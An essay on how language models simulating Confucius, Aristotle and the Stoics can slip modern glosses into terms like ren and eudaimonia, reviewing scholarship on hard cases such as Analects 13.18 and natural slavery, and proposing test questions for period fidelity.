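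In *Analects* 17.21, the disciple Zai Wo proposes to mourn his parents for one year instead of the customary three, and says he would feel comfortable doing so. Confucius tells him to go ahead, but after Zai Wo leaves, Confucius says he is not *ren*, explaining that a child spends its first three years in its parents' arms. Confucius is judging whether a son's feeling for his parents takes the form that their care for him calls for, which *li* (ritual propriety) supplies. The shorter mourning would injure nobody, so a reader who takes *ren* to mean "benevolence" will find the verdict harsh or arbitrary.

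Scholars also disagree about how closely *ren* depends on *li*. *Why Observing Li Is Not the Instrument to Attain Ren* (Zhang, 2023) sorts their views into four positions. Some see *li* as one useful way to acquire *ren* that a better method could replace. Others consider it indispensable. *Li as Cultural Grammar* (Li, 2007) compares *li* to the grammar of a language and *ren* to its mastery. Herbert Fingarette went further and defined *ren* in terms of *li*. Tu Wei-ming reversed the definition, treating *li* as the outward expression of *ren*, so people may revise a rite that no longer expresses it.

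Zhang defends a version of this last view. His best evidence is that Confucius says Guan Zhong, a powerful minister of an earlier century, did not understand *li*, yet credits him with *ren*. This counts against Fingarette's view, but not decisively. Confucius was praising Guan Zhong for keeping the peace among the states without war, and may have meant only that he achieved what a person of *ren* would achieve.

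All four positions connect *ren* to ritual in some way, and "benevolence" doesn't suggest that connection. Still, Lau was not wrong to use it. Caring for others is one of Confucius's explanations of *ren*, and a translator can reasonably choose a short equivalent after explaining the rest in an introduction, but a chatbot's answer usually comes without one.

### Virtues or roles

"Benevolence" also makes *ren* sound like a trait a person has, like patience. Many scholars accept this reading. Bryan Van Norden, in *Virtue Ethics and Consequentialism in Early Chinese Philosophy* (2007), interprets the early Confucians as virtue ethicists. A virtue ethics, as he describes it, explains what a flourishing human life is, which virtues it requires, how people acquire them and what human beings are like.

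Slingerland reaches a similar conclusion, but he distrusts lists that match Confucian virtues to Aristotelian ones. He thinks the two traditions are alike in how people become good. In both, people train in a shared practice until they are inclined to act rightly, and then they can judge when to depart from a rule. Confucius accepted silk caps where the rites prescribed hemp, because silk was thriftier. But when others began to bow after climbing the steps to the hall, he kept bowing before climbing them, because he considered the new habit arrogant. Slingerland compares this kind of judgement to Aristotle's practical wisdom.

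Rosemont and Ames (2016) reject the comparison. They argue in *Confucian Role Ethics* that a person has no self apart from his relationships, and that being good means being good as a son, a teacher or a neighbour. On this view, *ren* is a way of conducting oneself with others and cannot be separated from that conduct. They report that, when translating the *Analects*, they found many passages about people in their roles but none describing those people as free or autonomous. One objection is that Aristotle also expects virtuous people to adapt to circumstances. According to *On Confucian Role Ethics*, a post on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, Ames would answer that Aristotle still treats virtues as capacities that belong to individuals.

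The missing language of autonomy counts against reading Confucius as a Kantian, but much less against Van Norden's reading, because Aristotle's virtuous citizen is not a modern autonomous individual either. Rosemont and Ames have more than a historical aim, since they also want an ethics that can address present-day inequality. They describe theirs as "suitably modified for our modern sensibilities", which makes it at least partly what Rorty calls a rational reconstruction. But they are right that an account of *ren* as a private quality leaves out much of what the *Analects* discusses.

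Shun (2009), in *Studying Confucian and Comparative Ethics*, objects that comparisons in this debate usually apply a Western philosophical framework to Chinese texts. Scholars ask whether Confucius was a virtue ethicist, but seldom whether Aristotle had an adequate account of *li*. If they did, Aristotle would seem to fall short, since he says little about how ritual forms character. Van Norden's description of virtue ethics is an example, because its first item, a flourishing life, comes from Aristotle. A model asked in English to explain Confucian ethics is likely to start from the same categories, because so much of the English writing on the subject does.

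### Happiness, flourishing or neither

"Flourishing" became a favoured translation of *eudaimonia* fairly recently. The older choice is "happiness", which in present-day English often means a mood. A mood can change from one day to the next, but Aristotle says that one day does not make a man blessed, just as one swallow does not make a spring. He also denies that a child can be *eudaimon* (the adjective form), though children are often happy.

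J. L. Ackrill, in "Aristotle on *Eudaimonia*" (1974), held that the Greek word means something like "the best possible life". John Cooper, in *Reason and Human Good in Aristotle* (1975), preferred "flourishing", which suggests using mature powers well over a long period. But plants and horses also flourish, and Aristotle says that no horse is *eudaimon*.

In "Two Conceptions of Happiness" (1979), Richard Kraut defended the older translation of eudaimonia, "happiness", arguing that Aristotle and modern speakers are discussing the same thing but judge it by different standards. Modern speakers call people happy if their lives meet the standards they set for themselves. Aristotle also required that those standards be the right ones for a human being. On Kraut's view, Aristotle would tell a contented idler that he is wrong to think himself happy. If a translator writes "flourishing" instead,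 the idler can agree that he is not flourishing, still call himself happy, and no longer be disagreeing with Aristotle.

A question in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (I.10–11) shows what each word can and cannot convey. The Athenian statesman Solon advised people to call no one *eudaimon* until he was dead. Aristotle asks whether a man's *eudaimonia* can change even after death, since people think his children can still bring him honour or disgrace. He concludes that the children's fortunes may affect the dead a little, but not enough to make them *eudaimon* or to take *eudaimonia* away.

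Aristotle asks whether the fortunes of a man's descendants can affect his *eudaimonia* after he dies. The question makes sense if *eudaimonia* means something like "the best possible life", as Ackrill suggests. It is absurd if *eudaimonia* is a feeling, and "flourishing" hardly helps, since the dead neither feel nor flourish. Suppose a man devotes his life to his family's farm and dies content, and a year later his son gambles it away. One can reasonably ask whether the man's life went as well as he thought. A simulated Aristotle who dismisses the question, or turns it into advice about leaving a legacy, has probably reasoned from the English word used to translate *eudaimonia*.

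A translation of *eudaimonia* also has to work for Aristotle's opponents. Aristotle thought that *eudaimonia* requires some external goods, such as friends and a measure of wealth, and that it is nonsense to call a good man *eudaimon* while he is being broken on the wheel. The Stoics did call such a man *eudaimon*, because they held that virtue is enough. "Flourishing" makes the Stoic claim sound like a misuse of words, and "happiness" makes it sound like a claim about tolerating pain. Julia Annas, in *The Morality of Happiness* (1993), keeps "happiness" for all the ancient schools. She argues that they started from a shared, minimal notion of a life that goes well as a whole and then disagreed about what such a life contains.

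Annas's choice seems best for simulation, provided the model explains it. If a simulated Aristotle recommends "flourishing" and a simulated Stoic recommends "inner peace", a user may want some of each and never learn that the two schools gave rival answers to the same question.

### An "ought" that Aristotle lacked

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe found a similar problem in the much more ordinary word "ought". In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), she argued that Aristotle has no equivalent of its modern moral sense. Saying that someone morally ought to keep a promise suggests that a law requires him to keep it and that he is condemned if he doesn't. Anscombe traced this sense to Christianity, which had understood morality as God's law. Many philosophers later gave up belief in a divine lawgiver but kept the word. She compared this to keeping the notion of a criminal after abolishing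 criminal law and the courts.

Anscombe thought that when Aristotle says what people should do, his "should" is closer to the one in "a machine should be oiled", which means that running without oil is bad for the machine. Aristotle says "unjust" or "cowardly" where a modern writer says "morally wrong".

Anscombe's claim needs some qualification. Aristotle offers more than advice about one's own good, since he holds that certain acts, such as murder and adultery, are always wrong, and that virtuous people act for the sake of what is fine. Anscombe herself listed the Stoics among believers in a divine law, so "you morally ought" may fit Epictetus better than it fits Aristotle.

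Alt makes a similar argument about Confucius. He says that moral judgements are meant to hold for everyone regardless of their purposes, and he finds no such judgements in the fourth book of the *Analects*, only flexible advice to particular people. He assumes, following Bruce and Taeko Brooks, that this book preserves Confucius's actual sayings and that most of the other books are later. Slingerland calls the Brookses' position "extremely speculative".

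If Anscombe is even partly right, a user's question can itself introduce a modern concept. If a user asks a simulated Aristotle whether it is morally wrong to deceive an employer and he answers "yes", he has accepted a modern question. He would be more faithful if he asked what sort of person deceives in this way and whether the deception is unjust.

### Can one moral language be translated into another?

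MacIntyre suspected that problems like these have no general solution. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that a community's language carries its beliefs. For example, the Irish name for a city in Northern Ireland, Doire Columcille, recalls the saint said to have founded a monastery there, while the English name, Londonderry, recalls the settlers from London. Replacing one name with the other therefore also changes the beliefs expressed. MacIntyre thought modern English especially unsuited to carrying a tradition because its many speakers share few beliefs. He argued that to understand an unfamiliar tradition, someone has to learn its language as a "second first language", the way a child would, and that only a person who has done this can tell which of its sentences have no equivalent in their own language.

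The most radical version of this position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy*, is that one tradition's questions and answers cannot even be stated meaningfully in another. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued against such views in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). He said that we would have no reason to think some noises were a language unless we could work out what many of them mean, and that we can do this only by assuming that the speakers believe mostly true and familiar things. We can identify disagreements only against this background of agreement.

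Davidson's argument succeeds against the idea that an ethics could be wholly alien to us. Anyone who can report that Confucius linked *ren* to mourning has understood a good deal of him. But the argument does not show that every word has a one-word equivalent. MacIntyre could accept that people can explain a foreign concept at length, because he needed only the weaker claim that some sentences lose part of their meaning when a translator replaces each with a single sentence. The translations of *Analects* 12.1 support his claim.

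In a 1991 essay, MacIntyre also doubted that Confucians and Aristotelians share enough to judge each other's views. Slingerland replies that their shared account of moral training gives them a place to start. He suspects that MacIntyre saw so little common ground partly because he relied on a contested interpretation of the *Analects* by Ames and David Hall.

Kallio (2022), in *The Dialogue between Confucianism and its Translations*, argues that comparing several translations of *ren* can add to the understanding Chinese readers already have. This is plausible, because a word people use every day can seem clearer than it is, and a foreigner's struggle to translate it can reveal choices between meanings that they had not noticed. A model simulating Confucius could apply this by keeping the word *ren*, explaining what it means in the passage at hand, and mentioning a rival translation when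 the difference would affect the advice.

In the invented case of the sick father, both simulated thinkers used *ren* and *eudaimonia* untranslated but still gave ordinary modern advice. Keeping the original word is not enough without an explanation of what the concept requires of this son and why.

### ChatGPT's *Analects*

*Diagnosing the Cultural Gap in Machine Translation of Classical Chinese* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares ChatGPT's translation of the complete *Analects* with Legge's. The two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.906, on a measure that ignores word order and reaches 1 when the weighted word frequencies are in identical proportions. But only 32.5 per cent of the distinct content words found in either version appeared in both. A program that groups words that tend to occur together found two topics in Legge, government and personal morality, and seven overlapping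 ones in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's language was also less emotional. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT's translation captures the main themes but dilutes the book's culture and ethics.

These numbers do not support such a strong conclusion. They all measure distance from a single translation, by the Victorian missionary Legge. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they do not treat Legge as a gold standard, but they still interpret most of the differences as ChatGPT's failures. Two good human translations might also share few words. It is also not obvious that a book of short sayings on many subjects should have two topics rather than seven. Legge's stronger emotional language may come from Victorian English rather than from Confucius.

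The researchers also describe "benevolence", "gentleman" and "rites" as modernised, general words. All three are standard in scholarship. "Gentleman" translates *junzi*, the *Analects*' term for a person of cultivated character. Several of the human translators in oook.info's *Comparing translations from The Analects* use it. The same page shows that Legge translated *junzi* inconsistently, as "a man of complete virtue" in 1.1 and "the superior man" in 4.16.

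Some of the errors that Dong and colleagues list are doubtful too. They object that ChatGPT's "Education should have no class distinction" is too literal and unhistorical, but Legge translates the same saying as "In teaching there should be no distinction of classes". They also fault "knowledge" where a disciple asks about wisdom, although Legge uses "knowledge" when the same disciple asks the same question in 12.22. They set aside a second AI translation, by Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, partly because it kept Chinese terms and added explanations in brackets, which made its vocabulary harder to measure. But a careful scholar might treat *ren* the same way.

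One of their examples is a real misreading. *Analects* 14.23 says that the *junzi* reaches upwards and the petty person reaches downwards. ChatGPT wrote that gentlemen reach high positions and petty people reach low ones. Commentators have disagreed about what exactly lies above and below, but they usually take the contrast to concern character or understanding. Elsewhere Confucius says that he would rather remain poor and obscure than prosper by abandoning the right way, so he can hardly have thought that good people end up in high office. By making the contrast about rank, ChatGPT also undoes one of his best-known innovations. The translator Charles Muller explains, in notes reproduced by the Wabash Center, that *junzi* originally meant a prince's son and that Confucius used it for someone who had made progress in cultivating himself.

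Dong and colleagues do not say which version of ChatGPT they used, and a current model might well get 14.23 right. But the usual automatic scores are unlikely to show whether it does. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen scoring methods on 1,031 pairs of texts, each pairing a machine translation of classical Chinese with a copy containing one deliberate error. In one copy, a man who had looked "very serious" looked "very colorful", because the classical word for a facial expression now usually means colour. Only one method, which compared the text with a human translation, reliably penalised modern meanings of this kind, and none reliably penalised changing a duke to a king.

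Specialists can find such errors, at least in small samples. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had experts mark 60 translations of the Greek physician Galen by three commercial models. The models averaged 95.2 out of 100 on a work of medical theory and 79.9 on a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. Two recipe passages full of rare terms accounted for most of the difference, and the researchers suggest using the rarity of a text's words to predict where a model will fail. That check would not flag *ren* or *eudaimonia*, because both words are common in their texts. Every model can supply an English equivalent for them, so a specialist would have to examine what a simulated thinker infers from that equivalent.

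## Which commitments does a modern gloss leave out?

A tester can find out what a simulated thinker infers from a word like *ren* or *eudaimonia* by asking about cases where the tradition's texts conflict with present-day common morality. Where the two agree, a faithful reply and a modern gloss look the same. Confucian, Aristotelian and Stoic texts all contain such conflicts. The most disputed is the Confucian case about whether a son should report his father for stealing a sheep.

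### The son who conceals his father's theft

The governor of She, in the state of Chu, told Confucius about a villager known as Upright Gong, who had testified against his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answered that upright people where he came from behaved differently. Fathers there covered up for their sons, and sons for their fathers, and uprightness (*zhi*) lay in doing so (*Analects* 13.18).

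Translators disagree about how much the son does to protect his father, who stole a sheep. In Slingerland's translation, quoted on the podcast page *Episode 13 of "This Is the Way"*, the son "covers up" for him. Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, prefers "does not disclose", because Confucius never tells the son to lie or to obstruct an investigation.

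Most people could forgive a son for keeping quiet about his father's crime, but Confucius calls his silence upright. He gives no reason, so his readers have had to supply one. Some defenders take uprightness to mean acting on one's true feelings. A son loves his father, and informing on him would be false to that love. Others start from *Analects* 1.2, which makes love within the family the root of *ren*. They argue that a son who informs on his father does more lasting harm than if he failed a stranger, because he damages the love from which his concern for strangers grows.

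Huang thinks neither argument will persuade anyone who already doubts Confucius, and he offers a third. In early Chinese texts, an upright person also straightens people who are crooked. *Analects* 4.18 tells children to remonstrate gently with parents who do wrong. A father whose son has denounced him will resent the son and stop listening, so the son stays silent to keep the chance of persuading him to return the sheep. The authorities can still investigate, but Confucius thought punishment deters people without teaching them shame.

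This reading explains why Confucius uses the word "upright" at all, but he does not mention remonstration in 13.18. If silence were right only because it helps the son reform his father, a son with an incorrigible father would have no reason to keep silent. Huang expects the son to keep trying, but Confucius does not make this a condition.

An older retelling makes the passage easier for a modern reader to accept. In *Lü's Spring and Autumn*, a compilation of the third century BCE, Gong reports his father and then offers to take the punishment himself. When the authorities agree, he asks whether anyone in the state is safe if they punish a man so honest and filial, and they let him go. Confucius remarks that Gong has used one father to win two reputations. A simulated Confucius who relied on this story could say he objected only to Gong's vanity. Huang argues that Confucius would have disapproved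 even if Gong had been sincere, and the *Analects* supports this reading, since Confucius says nothing there about Gong's motives.

### Twenty years of argument over one sheep

The modern dispute began around 2002, when the philosopher Liu Qingping published several articles that blamed Confucian family ethics for favouritism and nepotism in China. According to Zhang Jinzhi's interview with Guo Qiyong, Guo was the first to answer him, arguing that relatives who denounce each other destroy the most basic bonds of family and community. Deng Xiaomang, a Kant scholar, sided with Liu in 2006, and by 2011 the two camps had filled three volumes. That August, China's legislature published a draft law that would let courts compel witnesses to appear, but not the defendant's spouse, parents or children. The drafters said that forcing them to testify would harm family relationships.

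Liu (2009), in *May We Harm Fellow Humans for the Sake of Kinship Love?*, concentrates on the victim. One of his critics had assumed that the sheep belonged to a rich landowner. Liu replies that it may have been all a poor family owned, and that the son could have helped them by testifying. He judges the case by the principle "harm no one and benefit human beings". In his view, Confucius and Mencius accept that principle and abandon it only when it conflicts with love for their relatives. He cites Mencius's remark that a sage would not kill one innocent person to gain an empire.

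Later contributors argued about the meaning of *yin*, the verb for what father and son do. The historian Liao Mingchun reads it as a different word, one for a frame that straightens bent wood, so that father and son correct each other. In *“Concealment of the Offences of Kin”, Justice and the Moral Dilemma*, published in a Taiwanese journal, Wang Qingjie finds a second sense in the verb, a feeling of deep pain. Both proposals make Confucius easier to defend, which is a reason to be wary of them. He is replying to a story about a son who bears witness, and the natural opposite of bearing witness is keeping quiet. In *Revisiting “Concealment of Family Faults” in the Analects*, Khaw (2024) concludes from how the *Analects* uses the word that *yin* does mean hiding, and adds that hiding an offence is different from condoning it.

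### How to cite the passage and miss its point

A simulated Confucius could quote Analects 13.18 accurately, praise the bond between father and son, and then advise the son to urge his father to return the stolen sheep and to report him if he refuses, since the owner has the same claim to justice as anyone else. That argument would rest on a duty owed equally to everyone, and the family tie would only delay the son's report.

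A defense of concealment can also assume an impartial duty to testify. The legal scholar Fan Zhongxin defends concealment by arguing that a law should not demand what most people cannot do. Huang points out that if testifying is merely too much to ask, a son who manages it has done more than his duty and deserves extra praise, which Confucius does not give Gong.

Deng Xiaomang gives a different modern reason, explaining the exemptions for relatives in Western law as a right to privacy. Liu Shuijing replies in *也谈“亲亲相隐”的法律实质、法理依据及其人性论根基*, a paper on the legal side of the dispute, that the exemptions are immunities based on what the law can reasonably expect of people who love their families. On either account the law permits a son to stay silent, but Confucius made a stronger claim, because he was describing what an upright son does.

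A tester should ask whether a son who overcomes his love and testifies against his father for theft is more upright than one who keeps silent. Confucius's answer is no. A model that reasons from impartial duty and treats silence as a forgivable weakness should answer yes, and one that reasons from privacy should answer that it is up to the son. The tester can also repeat the question with a stranger as the thief. If the reasoning stays the same, the model has not been relying on kinship.

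### Shun's flight and Zai Wo's mourning

Mencius discusses a harder case involving Shun, a legendary sage-king famous for his devotion to a father who treated him badly. In *Jin Xin I* (7A35, in Legge's translation on the Chinese Text Project), a disciple asks what would happen if Shun's father committed murder. Mencius says the minister of justice would simply arrest him, and Shun could not forbid it, because the minister had received the law from a proper source. But he says Shun would throw away the kingdom like a worn-out sandal, carry his father off in secret and live with him by the sea, cheerful for the rest of his life.

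Mencius therefore accepts the law and also approves of escaping it. A modern gloss would keep the abdication, which looks like a principled resignation, and play down the escape. It would probably also show Shun suffering. Liu reports that Guo and the American philosopher Stephen Angle would find the story more satisfying if Shun felt grief. Liu asks whether a Confucian whose own innocent parent was the victim would still defend Shun.

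Scholars also disagree about whether Mencius thinks Shun does right. The blog post *What Is Shun's Awful Family Doing in the Mencius?* describes Angle's view that Shun satisfies his duties as both ruler and son. Another philosopher, Manyul Im, thinks that even an exemplary person will sometimes be overcome by emotion and do wrong. Im's reading is attractive, but it fits badly with the text, since Mencius calls Shun "cheerful" and gives no sign that he has anything to regret.

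One line in the mourning passage, *Analects* 17.21, is easy to misuse. The disciple Zai Wo had serious reasons for wanting to mourn his parents for only one year. In Standard Ebooks' *Book XVII*, he argues that people who give up ritual and music for three years will lose both, and that a year is a natural period because the old grain has run out by then and new grain has come up. When he says he would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing embroidered clothes after a year, Confucius replies, "If you can feel at ease, do it."

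Confucius means this as a rebuke, since he adds that a good man would not feel at ease. He later concludes from Zai Wo's ease that Zai Wo lacks *ren*. Out of context, the remark sounds like advice to mourn at one's own pace.

Mencius accepts shorter mourning from someone who is prevented from completing the full period (7A39). When a king wanted to shorten his mourning, a disciple suggested that one year was better than nothing. Mencius compared this to telling a man who is twisting his elder brother's arm to do it more gently. But when a prince who was not free to complete the full period asked for a few months, Mencius approved and said that even one extra day was better than none. A faithful simulation would therefore treat an employee whose company allows three days' leave differently from someone who could mourn for longer but chooses not to.

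Objections to long mourning are as old as its defense. The followers of Mozi, rivals of the early Confucians, attacked it as wasteful, and elsewhere in the *Mencius* a duke's own officials protest that earlier rulers never observed it. A simulated Confucian may know these arguments, but it would be anachronistic for him to concede on the grounds that grief is a private matter.

### Slaves by nature and the great-souled man

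Users who ask a simulated Aristotle about slavery may hear that he was a man of his time and would think differently today. This omits that some of his contemporaries disagreed with him. Aristotle reports in *Politics* that they thought slavery was contrary to nature, existed only by law, and was therefore unjust.

Aristotle's defense of slavery starts from the claim that ruling and being ruled occur everywhere in nature, as when the soul rules the body. He argues that some people differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul, and that they can follow reasoning but do not possess reason themselves. In his view, such people are slaves by nature and are better off with a master. He concedes to his opponents that some slaves are slaves only by law, since armies enslave whomever they capture, and he thinks this kind of slavery is neither natural nor good for either side. He also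 admits that nature often fails to give natural slaves the bodies that would identify them.

Some interpreters conclude that Aristotle's theory of natural slavery, taken strictly, condemned most of the slavery around him. But he also describes non-Greeks in general as a community of slaves, which suggests that he expected the theory to cover a great many real people. The theory may also be inconsistent, since later in the *Politics* he recommends promising slaves their freedom as a reward, even though he claims that slavery is good for them. A simulated Aristotle is therefore as wrong to defend all slavery as to renounce it. Developers have reasons to prefer the renunciation. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their makers' written rules, lists a reply defending slavery as an economic engine among its examples of bad answers.

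Greatness of soul, in Book IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, looks less dangerous than some other commitments, and readers may be less likely to notice when a modern gloss leaves it out. The great-souled man thinks himself worthy of great things and is right to. He accepts honours from good people as his due, likes to confer benefits and is ashamed to receive them. He has a slow step and a deep voice. Aristotle calls greatness of soul a crown of the virtues. Someone who deserves great honour and claims less has a vice, which Aristotle considers more common and worse than vanity.

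Modern readers have often disliked Aristotle's proud man. *Aristotle on Pride (Megalopsuchia)* quotes Bertrand Russell, who shuddered to think what a vain man would be like if this was the proud one, and who saw in the portrait the difference between pagan and Christian ethics. Translators have softened him. The older Oxford translation calls his virtue "pride", but the online version *Book 4* calls it "magnanimity", which in ordinary English suggests generosity to a beaten rival. A language model might soften him further by recommending healthy self-esteem, balanced by humility.

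A few scholars suspect that Aristotle's portrait of the great-souled man is ironic or merely reports what his contemporaries admired. But he calls greatness of soul the crown of the virtues, which is hard to reconcile with either reading. The *Posterior Analytics* gives a better reason for caution. There he notes that people apply the term both to men who cannot bear an insult, such as Achilles, and to men whom fortune does not disturb, such as Socrates. A great-souled man who resembled Socrates would be more likeable, but Aristotle would still not regard modesty about great merits as a virtue.

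### The mortal child

The Stoics argued that only virtue is good, because a good thing must always benefit whoever has it, and people can use money and health badly. In *The Enchiridion, or Manual, of Epictetus*, translated by Elizabeth Carter in 1758, Epictetus approaches the same doctrine by separating things in our power, such as opinion and desire, from things outside it, such as body, property and reputation. Modern popularisers often turn this into the advice to focus on what one can control. That advice is useful, but anyone can follow it while still believing that health is good and illness bad, which the Stoic doctrine denies.

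The Stoics disagreed about how to treat things other than virtue and vice. Aristo of Chios, a pupil of Zeno, refused to rank them, whereas Chrysippus allowed people to prefer health. Two later Stoics, Panaetius and Posidonius, reportedly thought that virtue was not enough without health and some means of living. Ancient critics complained that a "preferred" thing was just a good under another name. A simulated Stoic can reasonably take any of the recorded Stoic positions, as long as its answers reflect that the position is disputed.

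Epictetus applied the doctrine to his students' families. In George Long's translation of *The Handbook*, he advises them to begin with an earthen pot and remind themselves that it is only a pot, so that they will not be disturbed when it breaks. When they kiss a child or a wife, they should tell themselves that they are kissing a human being, "for when the wife or child dies, you will not be disturbed". In an 1890 edition of Thomas Wentworth Higginson's translation, Epictetus says only that "you can bear it". This is a gentler doctrine, because a person can bear a loss and still be shattered by it. A model that quoted Higginson word for word would repeat a gloss introduced by a human translator.

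In the usual modern version, which is gentler still, the child's mortality is a reason to treasure every moment. Epictetus may well have agreed, but that was not his purpose here. In another chapter, he observes that people call the death of a neighbour's child an accident of mortality but cry out when their own child dies. He wants them to judge both losses alike.

Robertson, a modern writer on Stoicism, agrees in *The Stoic Kiss of Death* (2021) that Epictetus meant the advice literally, as basic psychological training for students. Epictetus was not necessarily recommending coldness. In the *Discourses* he reproaches a father who ran away from his sick daughter's bedside, and Seneca thought that even a wise man's tears might fall against his will. Specialists would have to settle how much feeling remains in a parent who has completed the training, but a parent who grieves as everyone does,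 and is merely grateful as well, has not completed it.

### Seven questions

| Passage or doctrine | Question | An answer from the text | An answer from a modern gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analects* 13.18 | Is a son who overcomes his love and testifies more upright than one who keeps silent? | No | Yes, or it is up to him |
| *Mencius* 7A35 | How does Shun feel after years in hiding? | Cheerful, with no thought of the kingdom | Torn, and guilty about the victim |
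| *Analects* 17.21 | A man who is free to mourn for three years feels at peace after one. May he stop? | His peace shows that he lacks something | Yes, grief takes as long as it takes |
| *Politics* I | A dealer sells two captives, and only one of them can reason for himself. Whom does he wrong? | Only the one who can | Both |
| *Nicomachean Ethics* IV.3 | Is it good for a man of great merit to claim less honour than he deserves? | No, it is worse than vanity | Yes, it is modest |
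| Only virtue is good | Does a good woman's life get worse if she loses her health? | No, though she had reason to prefer health | Yes, but her character helps her to cope |
| *Handbook* 3 | Will a parent who has mastered the exercise be disturbed by a child's death? | No | Yes, but grateful for the time they had |

A model that has learned to sound ancient may give the harsher answer only because it is harsher. The tester therefore also has to ask the model to explain its answer, and compare the explanation with the arguments in the texts.

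### Whose Confucianism, and when?

Many living Confucians, Aristotelians and Stoics would choose some of the answers in the last column without thinking they were abandoning their traditions. Alasdair MacIntyre rejected natural slavery and later criticised the great-souled man for being ashamed to need help. If he was right that a tradition is an extended argument, such revisions are part of it, and a softened answer might accurately represent the tradition today.

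*More Than For The Sake of Defense* (Guo, 2009) quotes the American scholar John Berthrong, who calls passages like 13.18 "hard sayings" and describes two ways a tradition's heirs deal with them. Some argue that a saying does not mean what it plainly seems to mean. Others admit that it does, and say that it made sense in the ancient world but no longer suits ours. Berthrong regards Guo's defence of Confucius as a skilful example of the first approach. Guo disagrees, and insists that love of one's parents was always meant to extend to everybody.

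A revised doctrine can be authentic, as the objection says, but that does not justify attributing the revision to the founder. Whoever sets up a simulation can avoid this mistake by specifying a speaker and a date, which a request for "the Confucian view" does not do. "Confucius, as the *Analects* presents him" and "a Confucian philosopher writing in 2017" are different characters, and the same sentence may be faithful when attributed to one and false when attributed to the other.

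Specifying the present day is still not enough, because modern scholars don't share one softened position, and a compromise between their views would represent none of them. Huang maintains that a son should keep silent about his father's theft even today. The philosopher Lao Siguang thought one could keep Confucius's principle that uprightness takes different forms in different relationships while giving up his particular view of fathers and sons. Liu condemns the concealment outright and describes himself as personally anti-Confucian and academically "post-Confucian".

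Traditions can also grow stricter with time. Jing's study of traditional Chinese family law, *亲情与公义的共赢*, finds that a father could choose whether to conceal his son's crime, while a son became legally required to conceal his father's. The son could accuse his father only of rebellion and similar crimes. A model simulating a magistrate of the imperial period should therefore judge Upright Gong more harshly than Confucius did.

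Modern adherents who revise a doctrine know what they are revising. A present-day Aristotelian can say which premise of Aristotle's argument for slavery fails, such as the claim that some people can follow reasoning but cannot reason for themselves. When a model simulates such an adherent, a fair test of whether its revision rests on argument is to ask what the older doctrine was and why the tradition gave it up.

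### Tests that come close

No published experiment appears to have tested, in English or Chinese, whose reasoning a language model follows on the stolen sheep or natural slavery. The other five cases may well be untested too, so we don't know how current models would answer the questions in the table.

The nearest thing to *Analects* 13.18 is one of six scenarios in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026), which compares personas for models that give moral help. A friend confesses to a serious but non-violent offence and begs for secrecy, and the listener is torn between friendship and justice. The scenario would be close to the passage if the friend were a father, but it lacks the relationship between father and son on which Confucius's answer depends. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) studies how relationships affect models' judgements, but acknowledges that its English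 prompts and its dictionary of moral terms impose a mainly Western framing.

Testing a model in Chinese does not by itself test its grasp of the classical tradition. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) uses Chinese dilemmas that set one social value against another, but it tells the model to answer as itself, an AI assistant. *CMoralEval* (2024), a benchmark for Chinese models, is more relevant because it draws on Confucianism and other traditional sources to define five fundamental principles: goodness, filial piety, ritual, diligence and innovation. It counts any act that violates one of them as wrong. Upright Gong would fail on filial piety, and a son who kept silent might fail on goodness, so the benchmark could count both as wrong without identifying which was upright. Innovation is a surprising inclusion, since Confucius says of himself in *Analects* 7.1 that he transmits and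 does not innovate.

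## Can a present-day model keep modern knowledge and attitudes out?

Researchers have measured how well general-purpose models keep later facts and prose out of period characters, and a few have also measured what happens to a character's values. Nobody seems to have tested a simulated Confucius on the case of the stolen sheep. Most of the existing work uses persona prompting.

### Three kinds of leak

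Suppose a Roman landowner asks a simulated Seneca how to treat his household slaves. In his forty-seventh letter, the real Seneca tells masters to talk and dine with their slaves and to treat them as they would want their own superiors to treat them, but he does not call for an end to slavery. The simulated Seneca might leak later knowledge by mentioning that later governments abolished it. He might leak later style by giving his advice in the even-handed, encouraging paragraphs of a present-day chatbot. Or he might leak later values by telling the landowner that nobody may own another human being. That last reply could be written in good period prose and contain no fact that a Roman lacked.

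Modern knowledge leaks into the simulation because a prompt doesn't remove it from the model's parameters. The style also drifts toward the present, since most of the training text is recent and post-training then reinforces the Assistant's way of writing in particular.

Later values can also enter through the training text, since most of the text about slavery condemns it. Another route is preference training, a common part of post-training in which people, or another model applying written rules, choose the better of two replies. A reply that defends slavery will usually lose, whichever character is speaking. The same parameters produce every character, so training a model not to defend slavery as the Assistant may also make it less likely to defend slavery as Aristotle.

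### Imitating the prose of 1914

In 2025, Underwood and colleagues began by testing whether GPT-4o could imitate period style. They gave it passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year of publication, and asked it to continue in the same style for at least 200 words. They gave the model one period example in one version of the test and twenty in another.

People are not good at dating short passages, so the researchers trained a second model to do it, using American English from 1810 to 2009. This dating model placed most of the genuine passages in the early twentieth century and most of GPT-4o's continuations in the twenty-first. To measure the difference, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

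JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero when the two sets of dates have the same distribution. GPT-4o's result was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so the extra examples did not help.

Researchers gave GPT-4o a 1913 passage about film projectors that breaks off just as the writer turns to the use of cold light in photography. GPT-4o continued that cold light had "revolutionized" the field and recommended it for wildlife and candid pictures. The researchers gave the same passage to GPT-1914, a small model (774 million parameters) they had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, at an estimated cost of $1,440. GPT-1914 wrote about collodion paper and gelatine plates. Its advice was muddled (the exposure "must not exceed one second at least"), but its continuations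 diverged from genuine prose by only 0.006.

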